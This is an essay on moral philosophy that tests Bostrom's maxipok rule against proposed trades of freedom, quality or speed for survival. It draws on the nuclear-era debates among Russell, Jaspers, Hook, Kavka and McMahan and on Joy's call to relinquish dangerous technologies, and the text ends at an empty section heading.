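# Trading Freedom and the Quality of the Future for Survival: Counterexamples to the Maxipok Rule

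## The maxipok rule and what a counterexample to it must show

Maxipok is the rule of thumb that anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome in which humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is, roughly, either extinction or a permanent loss on a comparable scale. The name is short for "maximize p(OK)". The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the rule in *Existential Risks* (2002), after surveying many ways such a catastrophe could happen.

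Maxipok considers only the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Critics have therefore asked what the rule recommends when raising that probability means sacrificing something else people care about. Suppose that constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, a world government nobody could remove, or a permanent end to technological progress would make extinction less likely. The question is whether maxipok endorses these things and, if it does, whether that is a reason to give it up.

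### Two statements of the rule

Bostrom's 2002 wording is "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is one that avoids existential disaster. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) repeats this almost unchanged, with "catastrophe" in place of "disaster". In 2002 he offered it as a rule of thumb for "moral action", and in 2013 for "impersonal moral action", the kind that flows from concern for humankind as a whole. The rule is therefore not meant to guide personal choices, such as how a parent spends the evening.

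Both papers include the disclaimer that maxipok is at best a "prima facie suggestion" and has no absolute validity, because there are clearly other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom wanted an aid to setting priorities because he thought that altruism is scarce and that people waste much of it on "feel-good projects".

He also distinguished the rule from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does, and his example is a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy and has been spreading ever since. The worst case is therefore always extinction, so under maximin everyone should enjoy themselves as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it takes probabilities into account.

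The argument for giving one goal so much weight relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future could hold at least ten quadrillion human lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom (2003) had already concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that, for utilitarians who want the largest possible total of well-being, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

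He did not claim that everyone must agree. Utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway would have to weigh preventing catastrophe against other goals. He said only that the answer for mixed ethical views, which add non-utilitarian elements, depends on what those elements are.

### What counts as an OK outcome

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines such a catastrophe as either a premature end to intelligent life from Earth or a drastic loss, which nobody can ever reverse, of its chances of developing well. In this literature, "humanity" means the whole line of intelligent life that began on Earth, so it could include descendants who no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, physics guarantees that humanity will end at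 some point, and an ending that came only when it was physically unavoidable would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. For Bostrom, extinction is premature if it comes before humanity has developed roughly the technological capabilities feasible for it.

The other half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but their prospects are lost. Bostrom included futures that are "dismally and irremediably flawed". A flaw is dismal if it leaves room for only a small part of the value that was possible, and irremediable if it cannot feasibly be fixed later. Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2002 paper. He classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. He listed a stable and repressive world government that realized very little of what was possible as an existential disaster.

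Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She accepts that "a large fraction" is vague. She writes that one might set it at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

That is a wide gap, and it will matter below. "OK" is a threshold that both a mediocre future and a splendid one meet, and maxipok does not rank the splendid one higher.

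### The survival-only rule

Many objections to maxipok are actually objections to a cruder rule, under which only the survival of civilization matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, states this rule separately as Max-PS, or more plainly the "survival-only rule": seek to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives. A permanent global dictatorship counts as a success under this rule, but under maxipok it is a failure of the same order as extinction.

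The survival-only rule and maxipok can give opposite recommendations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a worldwide surveillance system would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 4% but have an 8% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny, and that no other catastrophe is in play. Building the system raises the probability of survival from 90% to 96%, so the survival-only rule recommends it. But it lowers the probability of an OK outcome from 90% to 88%, so maxipok recommends against it.

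In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population would itself create very significant existential risks, at least without adequate safeguards. So the objection that maxipok would require us to build a police state to avoid extinction applies, as it stands, to the survival-only rule, and it needs further argument to apply to Bostrom's.

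The two rules also differ on AI takeover. Suppose AI systems killed every human and carried on without us. *Beyond Existential Risk* would count this as the survival of human-originating civilization, so the survival-only rule would give no reason to prevent the takeover. Maxipok would give a reason if the civilization the AI systems built was worth little.

### The general form of the counterexample

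A better counterexample has no eternal tyranny in it. Take the present course of events. Let p1 be the probability that it leads to an OK outcome, and let v1 be the average value of the future if it does. Now introduce a safer course. It has a higher probability of an OK outcome, p2, but the future it leads to is worth less on average, v2. Maxipok prefers the safer course whenever

p2 > p1.

Expected value, with catastrophe set at zero, prefers it only when

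p2 × v2 > p1 × v1.

Whenever the first inequality holds and the second fails, maxipok picks the option with less expected value. Rearranging the second inequality shows that added safety is worth a loss of value only if the proportion lost is smaller than 1 − p1/p2. Raising the probability of an OK outcome from 50% to 75% would justify giving up to a third of the future's value. Raising it from 80% to 88% would justify giving up about 9%, and raising it from 99% to 100% only 1%.

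Take the middle case and let the loss be 15%. If v1 is 100, the present course has an expected value of 80. The safer course has 0.88 × 85, or 74.8. Maxipok chooses it anyway. (Strong World Government, the central example in *Beyond Existential Risk*, is a case of this kind.)

The size of the future multiplies v1 and v2 alike, so it cancels out of the comparison and gives no extra reason to favor safety. *Astronomical Waste* concerned a different trade, between safety and speed. In it, Bostrom claimed that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. That is plausible because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of that length wastes only a small fraction of the whole. But a loss of quality that persists for as long as civilization does grows in proportion to the size of the future.

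Setting the value of catastrophe at zero is a simplification that sometimes matters. Some catastrophes, such as a pleasant world that never advances, would leave much of value, so averting them is worth less than the inequality implies. Others, such as endless misery, would have negative value, so averting them is worth more. Maxipok treats all existential catastrophes alike, although Bostrom grants that they are not bad by definition and that one could even be beneficial if it pre-empted something worse.

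### Three things to establish

The arithmetic is easier than turning it into an objection to maxipok. To do that, a critic must show that maxipok recommends the option, that the option is worse or impermissible, and that the loss it brings is not itself an existential catastrophe.

To show that maxipok recommends an option, the critic must include every existential catastrophe in p2, including any that the option itself makes more likely. Since maxipok is a maximizing rule, the option must also beat every available alternative, not just inaction. These requirements help defenders of maxipok considerably. Bostrom warned that people could exploit speculative alarm to justify oppressive security bureaucracies, or restrictions on the civil liberties "that keep societies free and sane", and that existential risk could rise as a result. A thought experiment can legitimately stipulate all this away,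 but the more it stipulates, the less we can learn from it about any policy that a government might adopt.

**The verdict on the option.** The option can be faulted for yielding less value, which is what the inequality expresses, or for wronging people, whatever value it yields. Spying on innocent people, killing them or ruling them without their consent might be wrong even if it made the future better. Philosophers call a moral limit of this sort a side constraint, meaning that it restricts the permissible means even when breaking it would produce more good.

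A contributor to *Is existential risk a useless category?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a related distinction. Thinking in terms of existential risk might lead people to neglect better causes or to do active harm. The contributor added that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would see no fundamental difference between the two.

The two complaints call for different repairs. Dropping maxipok and maximizing expected value directly would address the complaint about lost value, but not the complaint that people have been wronged. Duration also affects them differently. A brutal regime that lasted ten years and left no trace would barely change the value of a future measured in millions of years, so the complaint about value would nearly vanish, while the complaint about wrongs would keep its full force. Permanent, mild dullness could make the future much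 less valuable while hardly wronging anyone.

Bostrom acknowledges the rule's harder implications. In his 2002 paper, he argues that if a country insisted on developing a technology very likely to destroy the world, the need to prevent this would override the normal prohibition on violating national sovereignty. Still, someone who believes in side constraints can accept maxipok as a guide to which goals matter most and deny that it permits every means of achieving them. Bostrom's disclaimer about other moral ends leaves room for this position.

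**The size of the loss.** If the loss is permanent and large enough, the futures the critic counted as OK are not OK, and maxipok does not recommend the option. On Greaves's expected-value definition, with the threshold at 50%, the earlier step from 80% to 88% would itself be an existential catastrophe if it reduced the value of a surviving future by more than about 55%. With the threshold at 90%, the reduction would have to exceed about 91%. A counterexample based on value therefore needs a loss between 9%, where the step stops being worthwhile, and whichever ceiling one accepts. A lower threshold narrows this range and so protects maxipok from counterexamples, but then nobody can apply the rule without first judging how good various futures would be.

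People have worried about losses in that middle range for some time. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) argued that smaller but lasting changes, for instance to social norms or political systems, might be as good a target for altruists as existential risk. Bostrom replied by e-mail that a permanent and "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe. He added that the concept is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they vary continuously, he wrote, one needs "a more complicated calculation".

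This is a real concession, though a reasonable one for a rule of thumb. Because maxipok was never meant to hold everywhere, one contrived case does not refute it. Evidence that such cases occur among the high-stakes decisions it is supposed to guide would damage it.

### Three families of cases

The candidate counterexamples fall into three groups. In cases of control, humanity accepts universal surveillance, global policing or a world government that nobody can remove in exchange for safety. In cases of early lock-in, it permanently fixes its values or institutions to end some danger, before anyone knows whether they are the right ones. In cases of stagnation, it stops technological progress to avoid the dangers that new inventions might bring. If the halt is permanent, Bostrom's definition already counts it as an existential catastrophe.

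## Survival against freedom in the nuclear debate, 1945 to 1982

The argument over how much freedom survival is worth is more than half a century older than maxipok. After 1945, some people wanted states to give up their sovereignty, willingly or not, to an authority strong enough to stop them from fighting. Others asked whether the citizens of free countries should accept communist rule if the alternative was nuclear war.

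### Peace imposed by threat

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was already defending an imposed peace in the week of the Hiroshima bombing. "Either war or civilization must end," he wrote in *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), a newspaper article he was drafting when news of the Nagasaki bomb arrived. He proposed an international authority with the sole right to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium, and enough troops to guard both. Nobody would be able to resist it, and he expected nothing worse than occasional revolts "that would be easily quelled".

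He doubted that either the United States or the Soviet Union would agree. He therefore described another course, less desirable but "still preferable to the total obliteration of civilized life". While the United States alone had the bomb, it could force every country outside a close military alliance with it to disarm. He thought this might require one or two wars, but that they would be short. He worried that respect for international justice would hold Washington back.

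Although Russell wrote that "we shall all perish" unless people acquired some common sense, the war he described would not cause human extinction. It would destroy the large cities and leave small farming communities, living as people had in the Dark Ages, without the resources or skill to build atomic bombs. He also assumed that a dominant power would make "ordered progress" possible again, and he did not explain how anyone would remove it if it governed badly. His argument therefore works only if the dominant power is benign or temporary. If that power were a permanent despotism, he would have been recommending endless oppression to avoid a collapse from which people might recover.

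By 1948 the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Russell (1948), in the letter *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, recalled that he had urged the countries in favour of control to form an alliance and "threaten Russia with war" unless it joined and permitted inspection. He acknowledged that Soviet armies might overrun Western Europe and send almost all its educated people to labour camps, and he expected that the damage to civilization there would then last for hundreds of years. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote, though he hoped that a few years' delay would allow the West to hold its lines in Germany and Italy.

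Historians of philosophy still argue over whether this was advocacy of preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that it was not, because Russell wanted a conditional threat that would make war unnecessary. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, calls the same position a conditional form of advocating preventive war. The difference is mostly verbal. Russell's letter to Marseille matters more, because in it he said he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and a condition he expected them to refuse was not much of a safeguard. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

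Blitz finds a gap in Russell's strategy. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned that public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down, even if that was the sensible choice, and Russell never answered him. If Kennan was right, the threat itself would have made a ruinous war more likely, and anyone using maxipok would have to count that risk against making the threat.

### Extermination and total rule

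The German philosopher Karl Jaspers rejected the view that everything else must give way to survival. He made his case in a 1956 radio speech and then at length in *The Atom Bomb and the Future of Man* (1958), published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. He began from an outlook as bleak as Russell's. *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) reports that he thought human beings were likely, and not just able, to exterminate themselves.

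Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, reconstructs Jaspers's argument that deterrence may postpone the final war, but miscalculation or desperation will eventually bring it on unless people abolish war itself. Jaspers saw totalitarianism as a danger alongside extermination. He took from Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who had analysed Nazi and Soviet rule together, the idea that totalitarianism tries to destroy the human capacity for freedom. Life under complete total rule, he wrote, would be "an artificial horror" that did not even resemble the life of animals in nature.

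Jaspers gave the dangers of the bomb and total rule equal weight. He argued that freedom is what makes a life human, so people may stake their lives, and even "all life", for a life worth living. Surrendering to total rule was therefore not an acceptable way to remove the bomb. He wanted people to refuse both total rule and nuclear war, and he thought they could do so only if enough of them changed how they lived and thought. He considered treaties and international institutions necessary but believed they would fail without that change.

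Jaspers's argument is stronger the longer total rule is expected to last. If it would last thirty years, treating it as equal to extermination seems indefensible, since the grandchildren of its victims could be free. If it would last forever, Jaspers's view is close to that of Bostrom, who also counts a permanent and sufficiently repressive world government as an existential catastrophe. Even then, the argument depends on the premise that a life without freedom is worth little or nothing, which many people who lived under dictatorships would have disputed about their own lives.

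People who die for freedom usually expect someone to enjoy it afterwards, or at least to remember them. On Bousquet's account, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who admired Jaspers's book, argued in 1961 that nuclear war would make a meaningful death impossible because it would destroy posterity too. So the honour traditionally given to people who choose death over servitude does not extend to a choice that leaves nobody alive.

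Arendt herself moved toward this view, despite what Jaspers had learned from her. *To the Summit-Reluctantly*, an editorial in the ethics and foreign affairs journal Worldview, reports her remark that thermonuclear weapons had made the old choice between liberty and death implausible. A man may make that choice for himself, but not for the whole human race.

This is an argument about who has the right to decide, and it would hold however long the tyranny lasted. It does not imply that a government should surrender, because a government that submitted to a permanent tyranny would also be choosing for everyone who came later, and they would have no more say than the victims of a war. Arendt's (1962) own answer was to remove the choice. In *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*, she wrote that political life could recover a minimum of stability only if people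 succeeded in "ruling out war from politics altogether", but she admitted that nobody knew how to do this.

### Whether tyranny can be undone

Between April and July 1958, the American magazine *The New Leader* published a debate between Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook on the choice that Arendt wanted to abolish. Hook opened with "Foreign Policy for Survival", in which he argued that the West should be prepared to risk nuclear war rather than accept communist rule, and that survival was not the highest good. Russell now took the other side, preferring communist domination to nuclear war if those were really the only options. Like Blitz, he did not think they were, because he saw a third possibility in a movement for disarmament and the abolition of war.

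Hook enjoyed pointing out that Russell had once wanted to threaten the Kremlin with atomic bombs. But Russell could have held the same values throughout. In 1948 he expected America to win a war against the Soviet Union, though he thought it would ruin Western Europe for centuries. Ten years later both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he thought a war might leave no human beings alive.

His main reason for preferring communist rule was that it would not last forever. Later generations could reform or overthrow even a terrible regime, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on whether domination would be permanent. Suppose that keeping nuclear weapons carries a 10% chance of nuclear war and a 5% chance of communist domination, while giving them up carries a 2% chance of war and a 40% chance of domination. Suppose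 also that war means extinction, and that domination is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent and does no lasting damage otherwise.

| Chance that domination eventually ends | OK outcome if the West keeps its weapons | OK outcome if it gives them up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 58% |
| 77% | about 89% | about 89% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 94% |

Maxipok recommends keeping the weapons if the chance of recovery is below about 77%, and giving them up if it is higher. Whether the rule favours surrender therefore depends on how long tyrannies last, which nobody tried to estimate with much care until the 2000s.

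Hook (1962) thought the chance of recovering lost freedom was poor. In his contribution to the symposium *The Cold War and the West*, he argued that underground resistance, which had worked against Hitler, would fail against a communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons. The resisters of the 1940s could count on other countries that were still free or still hostile to Hitler. A communist dictatorship would also organize its own underground to destroy the real one. Above all, the government could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be annihilated, and people who had disarmed because no cause was worth nuclear destruction would have the same reason to comply.

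That last argument is very good. Someone who gives in to the first ultimatum on these grounds has no obvious reason to refuse the second. But the argument does not show that such a regime would be permanent, since dictatorships can also soften or break up from the inside. The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 is some evidence for Russell, though not a clean test, because the Soviet Union never ruled the world and always had richer and freer rivals.

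Hook argued that free countries, unlike the dictatorship, could correct themselves. He conceded that the West still had many injustices, but thought citizens could remove them with enough courage and persistence as long as they could freely give or withhold their consent. He also compared how each side treated its critics. Britain had given the Order of Merit to Russell, whom Hook called its severest critic, while the Soviet authorities had disgraced the novelist Boris Pasternak.

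Hook also rejected the other half of Russell's comparison. He thought that people who said nuclear war would probably destroy mankind were wrong. If only one nuclear war in ten would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the chance of recovery from tyranny would have to exceed about 98%, rather than 77%, for giving up the weapons to be the safer course. Two people who valued freedom equally could therefore disagree about whether to give up the weapons.

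Hook also called it "patently absurd" to suppose that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives. He argued that the balance of terror might hold until both sides disarmed under inspection, and that unilateral disarmament in the meantime might leave the Western world "both Red and Dead". The balance did hold, but we can't infer from that how likely it was to fail.

### Choosing between two disasters

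In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka formally analyzed this choice. A superpower could keep its nuclear deterrent and risk nuclear war, or give it up and run a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka asked which was better on utilitarian grounds, given that nobody could put reliable numbers on the probabilities or the losses.

Kavka argued that the standard principles did not fit. Expected value cannot be calculated without the missing numbers. Maximin needs no probabilities because it compares only worst cases, but it would therefore let a remote chance of nuclear war outweigh a near certainty of domination. Kavka instead proposed minimizing the probability that any disaster happens, whether war or domination. He judged that giving up deterrence would make domination much more likely, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible.

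Kavka's principle is nearly maxipok, with domination counted as a catastrophe. In the example above, it corresponds to the row where tyranny never ends. Keeping the weapons leaves a 15% chance of disaster and giving them up leaves 42%, so under the principle the West should keep them. The principle is plausible when the two disasters are of similar size. But if domination would last one generation and nuclear war would end the species, adding their probabilities makes little sense, and Kavka's reasoning would protect present freedom far too much.

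A few years later, the philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986) reached the opposite verdict in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. He argued that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. This holds only if the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease, and side effects do not outweigh the gain. He thought that unilateral American disarmament, combined with non-nuclear defence, met these conditions and was therefore better than the deterrence of the time, though not necessarily the best policy available.

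McMahan and Kavka disagreed mainly over the probabilities. McMahan believed that deterrence had a significant chance of ending in nuclear war within about thirty years, because of false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons and an arms race in missiles suited to a first strike. He admitted that if this chance were very low, disarmament could reduce it only slightly and might increase the danger of domination by much more. The invented numbers above fail his test because disarmament cuts the risk of war by 8 percentage points but raises the risk of domination by 35.

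Unlike Russell's argument in 1958, McMahan's did not depend on tyranny eventually ending. He argued that most people would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people already under it seemed to, and that ensuring that future generations exist matters considerably more than ensuring that they are free of such rule. This applies even to a permanent tyranny, provided that life under it remains worth living. Someone comparing expected value can use this argument, but someone following Maxipok cannot, because the rule treats all existential catastrophes alike.

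McMahan replied to those who would rather die than live under Soviet rule that they could still choose death if the Soviets dominated them, whereas nuclear destruction would also kill everyone who preferred to live. This is a fair answer to people who claim to speak for liberty, though a sufficiently total regime might deny its subjects even the choice to die.

### Extinction as the end of all values

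The American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) complained in *The Fate of the Earth* that leaders on both sides spoke of nuclear war as if the annihilation of the warring nations, the end of civilization, the extinction of mankind and the end of all life on Earth were the same outcome. He insisted that these outcomes were different and would presumably call for different political responses.

Schell thought extinction was unlike any other loss because human beings are the source of the values by which they judge losses. When a person dies or a nation falls, others remain to mourn, remember and begin again. Extinction removes them too, along with everyone who would have been born. Freedom, justice and honour need people, so nobody can sensibly defend them by ending the human race. Schell went further and treated the stake as infinite, so that even a small probability of extinction warrants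 the same response as a certainty. He concluded, much as Russell had in 1945, that sovereign states must give up war as a way to settle their disputes.

His central point would hold even if tyranny were permanent. People living under it could still love their children, make music and tell each other the truth in private, while an extinct species could do none of this. But the argument establishes only that survival is necessary for value, not how much value a given kind of survival would contain. Jaspers worried that total rule might leave almost none.

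Schell treated the stake in human extinction as infinite, which implies that any reduction in the risk outweighs every finite loss, including the permanent loss of freedom. His premise would then justify a world police state, which he did not want, if it reduced the risk by even one in a billion. To avoid this conclusion, one has to give extinction a finite weight or count permanent tyranny as a loss of the same order, as Bostrom later did.

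## Giving up or delaying dangerous technology, 2000 to 2003

In the nuclear debate, only states could destroy civilization. They needed uranium and large factories, so the kind of authority Russell wanted could at least have known where to look. By 2000, some technologists expected small groups, or even individuals, would soon be able to do as much damage. One response was to stop developing the technologies that would make this possible.

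### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that people should stop developing some dangerous technologies. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of single molecules) because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered plague or a microscopic machine that built more of itself could spread around the world from one release. Joy also expected that people would need only knowledge to use these technologies, not rare materials or large facilities.

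Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. Humanity could spread into space, but most people would be left behind, and the dangers might follow those who went. It could also build shields. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed protective machines that would act as an immune system for the living world, but Joy objected that they might attack it. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

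He did not want to end all genetic engineering, because he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if people developed it carefully. His main fear about genetic engineering was that somebody would create a plague. But he never specified which research should stop and which could continue, and his critics mostly took him to mean that whole fields should stop.

Joy's precedent for giving up a dangerous technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. Biological weapons are hard to invent and easy to copy, so the United States would have created a threat to itself by developing them. The argument is good, but the precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the 1972 convention had no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret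 weapons programme for years after signing it.

Joy knew that verification would be harder this time, because the same commercial research could serve peaceful and destructive ends. He wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, with checks online and in laboratories. Companies would have to let inspectors see their secrets, presumably in exchange for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even when doing so would seriously harm them. He acknowledged that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action and would resist, but he did not discuss who would oversee the inspectors.

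### Replies to Joy

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but argued that Joy's remedy was too broad. Nanotechnology resulted from miniaturization across many industries, so nobody could cancel it like a single project. He said a ban would drive the work underground and leave the most dangerous expertise to the people least willing to follow rules. It would also deprive everybody else of possible treatments for cancer and other diseases.

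Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular designs. They might agree never to build a machine that can replicate in the natural environment, or they might build replicators that have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that the server's operators could stop them. In a letter to Wired, he conceded that such limits would not be enough by themselves, but said they would give people more time to develop defences. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so he and Joy agreed that safety would mean giving up some privacy.

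He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also replicate. He estimated that their harm was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks, because defences had evolved in response. This is only partly reassuring, because programmers improved those defences after successful attacks, and Bostrom observed in his 2002 paper that trial and error is futile against existential risks.

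The philosopher Max More went further than Kurzweil in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought that even fine-grained limits would bind only those willing to accept them. Nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he doubted that six billion people would give up technologies that also promised enormous benefits. He argued that a partial ban would disarm responsible developers and leave the technology to everyone else. He considered relinquishment a fantasy, and thought coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". More said he would argue separately that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail.

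These objections leave supporters of a ban with two unattractive options. A loosely enforced ban might increase the risk of catastrophe, in which case maxipok does not recommend it. A strictly enforced ban would need inspectors with access to many laboratories and computers, and anyone applying maxipok would have to count the risk that the inspectors' power becomes permanent. Joy's proposal can be a counterexample to the rule only if the ban works and its enforcers stay harmless.

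More objected even to a ban that worked. He found "mere survival" inadequate, and denied that relinquishment would be the most ethical choice if it improved the odds of survival but sacrificed knowledge and progress. Bostrom could agree with much of this, since he does not count survival without further development as success. But More pointed out that human beings were already going extinct one at a time, through aging, and that the technologies Joy wanted to stop might prevent this. Maxipok gives those deaths no weight unless they affect the chance of an existential catastrophe.

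Other critics doubted that such a drastic remedy was necessary. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, argued that Joy had ignored society's influence on technology. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and treaties had then greatly slowed the industry. Consumer boycotts were beginning to do the same to genetically modified crops. But Joy feared people working in small laboratories, who would be harder to find than a power plant and whom no boycott would reach. Brown and Duguid also thought, wrongly, it now seems, that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old.

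In excerpts published in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that people still can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies that did not exist. This objection is stronger against broad bans than narrow ones, because people can see that making smallpox deadlier is a bad idea without deciding whether biology as a whole is good for society.

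### Differential technological development

Bostrom agreed in 2002 that it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Leaky regulation may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does only a little harm, but a single breach could end humanity if it released destructive machines that replicate in the wild. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others.

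An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a general halt. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050, and each year in between carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18%. If researchers delay the dangerous technology by four years and bring the defence forward by four, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to about 4%. If instead everyone stops all research for fifty years and then resumes, the gap is still ten years and the risk is still about 18%. The halt helps only if people use the fifty years to become better at handling the danger.

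Bostrom's examples included developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, to come before advanced nanotechnology. He thought superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology were ready, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Superintelligence would have its own dangers, but he believed humanity would eventually have to face them anyway.

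He returned to relinquishment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that stopping all technological development would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, and that the loss would be so great that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He still supported giving up particularly dangerous work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make energy slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. He admitted that differential development is no lasting solution where attack keeps its advantage over defence even once technology is fully mature. Dertouzos's problem also remains, because people can usefully change the order of inventions only if they have some idea beforehand which ones are dangerous.

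Bostrom's alternative also conflicts with liberty. In his 2002 paper, he recommended that governments, by force if necessary, limit the uses of advanced nanotechnology and monitor compliance thoroughly until defences were ready. He also recommended developing surveillance technology, though he wanted citizens to be able to watch the agencies watching them. These restrictions differ from a permanent ban mainly in that they are meant to end.

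### The cost of delay

Max More had complained that caution leads to deaths. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put the loss of life from caution as high as he plausibly could, then argued that reducing existential risk matters far more.

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. At a hundred years per life, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He then made a second estimate for minds running on computers instead of biological people. He assumed that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, or roughly 10²⁹ potential lives lost per second of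 delay.

Figures like these seem to call for the fastest possible progress. But what matters for the comparison with safety is the proportion of the future that a delay wastes. Suppose that settlement would produce value at a steady rate for T years, until the resources run out, and that a delay of D years removes D of them. The delay then wastes D/T of the total. If it also raises the probability of success from p1 to p2, the test is the same as for a permanent loss of quality, and the delay is worth accepting when

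D/T < 1 − p1/p2.

Bostrom did not write out this formula, but it gives his figure of ten million years if T is a billion years and the probability rises from 99% to 100%. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% would justify a delay of almost twenty million years. A delay of one century loses a ten-millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by slightly more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

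The greater danger of delay may be that something else goes wrong in the meantime. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that civilizations that have not spread into space are more exposed to existential risks, so colonizing later loses more than the wasted resources. If existing dangers carried an annual risk of one in a million, a century of waiting would add about 0.01 percentage points of risk, a thousand times the loss from waste. The formula therefore has to use the total risk under each policy, including the risks that accumulate during the delay. Later models treat this in more detail.

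The calculation also depends on two assumptions about value. One is that good lives keep their value however many others there are, or at least that some important part of value works this way. Bostrom calls such views aggregative. The other is that a life counts the same whenever somebody lives it. He allowed that his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but even a low discount rate greatly shortens the delay that added safety can justify. At a constant rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the value of the future, so removing the last percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about one year instead of Bostrom's ten million. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting for moral goods, but anyone who accepts it cannot use his figure.

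For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, the argument implies that even very long delays lose relatively little value, but it does not support permanent stagnation. If humanity stayed on Earth with 10 billion people for as long as the supercluster might have lasted, it would achieve one ten-trillionth of the value in Bostrom's more conservative estimate. Even if this future were perfectly safe, a total utilitarian should therefore prefer it only if the chance of settling the supercluster were otherwise below about one in ten trillion.

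Supporters of a temporary pause must also count the chance that it is never lifted. Suppose a pause would raise the probability of avoiding other catastrophes from 90% to 91%, but would have a 2% chance of becoming permanent. The probability of an OK outcome would fall to about 89%. Someone following maxipok would reject the pause, and so would a total utilitarian.

But this result depends on how value is aggregated. Someone who thinks one flourishing planet would achieve half of everything worth achieving should prefer a perfectly safe and permanent halt to any gamble on settling the stars that has a less than even chance of success.

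### Priority for people now alive

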